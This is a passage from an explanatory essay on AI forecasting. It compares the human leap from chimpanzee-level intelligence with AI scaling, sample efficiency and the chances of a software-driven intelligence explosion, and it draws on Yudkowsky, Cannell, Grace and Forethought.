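Comparisons of model size with brain size depend heavily on whether parameters are matched to neurons or to synapses. Google's PaLM has 540 billion parameters, which is 33 times the number of neurons in the human cortex but only about 1/300 of the number of synapses, if each neuron has 10,000. Synapses are the better match for parameters, though still a loose one.

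Engineers can improve training code in ways that evolution cannot improve a genome. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is efficient but very rare in living things because half a wheel is useless and evolution cannot plan ahead. Engineers can go straight to the finished design. Yudkowsky concludes that building intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution at every stage, although evolution had a long head start. This is plausible for the design of a learning algorithm, but less clear for the environment in which learning happens. Animals learn in an environment that already exists in nature, while engineers may have to build one.

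Of the parallels between human evolution and AI, culture matters most for forecasts. As culture grew, the supply of experience that hominins could learn from went from nearly fixed to growing with the population. Language models start with much of that supply because developers train them on what people have written, so training them on more human text cannot produce the same transition again.

### Could a gain like language happen again?

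Cannell, who credits language with most of the human jump in ability, expects larger AI systems to gain new skills and knowledge. But Cannell considers changes as profound as language rare, and thinks that making a brain or an AI system bigger does not guarantee one.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that if humans pulled ahead by crossing a single threshold, such as the ability to share knowledge, AI cannot cross it again. He replies that humans may be only slightly past the threshold. People share ideas slowly through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy a complete skill from one to another or run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He also doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold.

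Yudkowsky also sets out a good counterargument, that going from no shared knowledge to a little could matter far more than going from a little to a lot. The history of printing suggests otherwise, because printing made knowledge easier to share and brought large gains long after people had learned to write. Neither argument is quantitative, but together they make it unsafe to assume either that AI will repeat the human jump or that it cannot.

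### A worked example in compute

It is possible to express the human advantage in the units of AI research. If a human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's and learns for twice as long, it gets six times the training compute. Cannell's allowance for better design raises this to about ten. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers, the loss that compute can remove falls as follows:

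remaining share of the loss = (compute ratio)^−0.093

| Change from chimpanzee to human | Compute ratio | Fall in removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the size | 3 | 10% |
| Twice the learning time as well | 6 | 15% |
| Cannell's allowance for design as well | about 10 | 19% |

Loss is a poor guide to individual abilities. A 19% fall in loss could take a learner past the point where it begins to find rules, or it could improve the learner only slightly. The fall is therefore weak evidence that humans needed a new design, even though it looks too small to explain the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

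The inputs are also rough. Humans may have only 1.4 to 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and nobody knows whether brains follow a scaling law like this one, let alone one with an exponent measured on small text models. The calculation leaves out culture, which gives children more and better material to learn from.

Recent AI progress is evidence against the idea that ten times the compute is always enough for a leap like the one from ape to human. From 2014 to 2023, the compute used to train language models grew about a million-fold, or tenfold every 18 months. If each tenfold increase had produced such a leap, AI would have made six of them by 2023. Progress was rapid, but not every step was that large. The effect of a tenfold increase must depend on where a system starts and what it has available to learn from.

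### Why small differences can mislead

People of very different abilities have nearly identical brains, and some have inferred from this that AI will progress from the level of the least able person to that of the most able almost immediately. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, rejects the inference in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) because breaking a mind is much easier than making one. Grace compares people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because of a broken fuel tank. Fixing one might take an afternoon, but an inventor whose first car is equally slow could need two centuries to build a rocket car.

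Harmful mutations could produce a wide range of human ability however hard intelligence is to design. In a standard model, the average number that a person carries is:

new harmful mutations per birth ÷ fraction of offspring that each one costs

If each birth added one new mutation and each mutation reduced reproductive success by 1%, people would carry 100 mutations on average, and most would carry between 80 and 120. The formula does not depend on how hard it would be to improve a healthy brain.

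Comparing humans with chimpanzees avoids part of this problem, because a chimpanzee is not a damaged human. The rest of the problem remains, because a chimpanzee shares almost all of a human's evolved design. Yudkowsky calls human intelligence the icing on a cake, and argues that anyone who could make the cake would soon manage the icing. That would be true of engineers who had built something like a chimpanzee, but not necessarily of engineers whose system only matches a chimpanzee on some tests.

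Selection effects could also make evolution look easier than it was. Intelligent observers find themselves only on planets where intelligence evolved, even if it almost never does. Yudkowsky compares this to picking a series of locks when each takes far longer, on average, than the time available. Among the few people who open them all, a lock that takes 100 hours on average takes no longer than one that takes ten, because anyone delayed by either lock ran out of time. Very unlikely steps in evolution should therefore be spread fairly evenly over the history of life.

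This makes it improbable that the step from ape to human was one of them. Suppose, as an example, that there were five such steps in 4.5 billion years. The chance that a given one took less than six million years is:

1 − (1 − 6/4,500)^5 ≈ 0.7%

The calculation does not rule out moderate luck. It also leaves open whether earlier steps, such as the origin of complex cells or of animal brains, were extremely unlikely. If the hard part came before apes, the short time from ape to human is weak evidence of how long engineers would need to build a mind from scratch.

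### How much experience a learner needs

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, and AI is far behind people on this measure. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million. The two models that Tian and colleagues compared each trained on a trillion tokens, or very roughly 750 billion words, about 5,000 times as much. Children also learn from what they see and touch, so counting only words exaggerates the gap, but they would need a great deal of such experience to make up the difference.

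Chimpanzees may be much closer to humans than language models are in how much they can learn from little experience. They needed about 11 times as many trials as young children on the oddity task, though this figure is uncertain and comes from only three animals. They also learn to climb, find food and use tools within a single lifetime. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but whatever lets a brain learn so much from so little probably evolved largely before the human and chimpanzee lines split.

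AI systems don't fit on a single scale with chimpanzees and humans, because they can write programs and prove theorems, which no chimpanzee can do, yet they need far more examples to learn than an animal does. Yudkowsky similarly called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow". Evolution turned apes into humans by changing brains that already learned efficiently, so it is a poor guide to how similar changes would affect a language model.

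They are also a poor guide to what would happen if AI became as sample-efficient as an animal. Developers already have far more text and compute than any brain has used, and a more efficient method could draw on all of it at once. This is a better argument for a possible jump than the chimpanzee comparison, because it depends on a gap researchers can observe today.

### Scale-dependent methods and an intelligence explosion

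Some forecasters think that AI could cause an intelligence explosion by improving its own software, even if the total amount of compute stayed fixed. Whether it could depends on how much past progress in software needed growing compute. Forethought compares two estimates for 2017 to 2025, based on the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues:

| Compute | Gain in efficiency | Time to double efficiency |
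|---|---|---|
| Grows as it did historically | 21,400-fold | about 7 months |
| Fixed at 10^18 operations | 155-fold | about 13 months |

Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so without it or a similar discovery, progress at fixed compute would have been even slower. This is a reason to expect less from AI systems that can improve software but cannot get more chips.

Forethought also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. If some methods work only above a certain amount of compute, researchers could not yet have found the ones that need more than they have. If an intelligence explosion began when training runs used 10^32 operations, there might be many methods left to discover that are useless at 10^27. The past rate of progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to the future rate.

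Both arguments rely on measurements of pretraining loss. Forethought suspects that the benefit of training on checkable problems also depends on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. Some improvements may instead help less as compute grows. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helped with little compute and became unnecessary with enough of it.

Scale dependence also affects which policies could slow AI down. Limiting the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, because many new methods would bring little benefit below the limit. Trying to hold back new algorithms while letting training runs grow would work worse. Forethought argues that with enough compute, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so researchers would need less skill to notice a better design.
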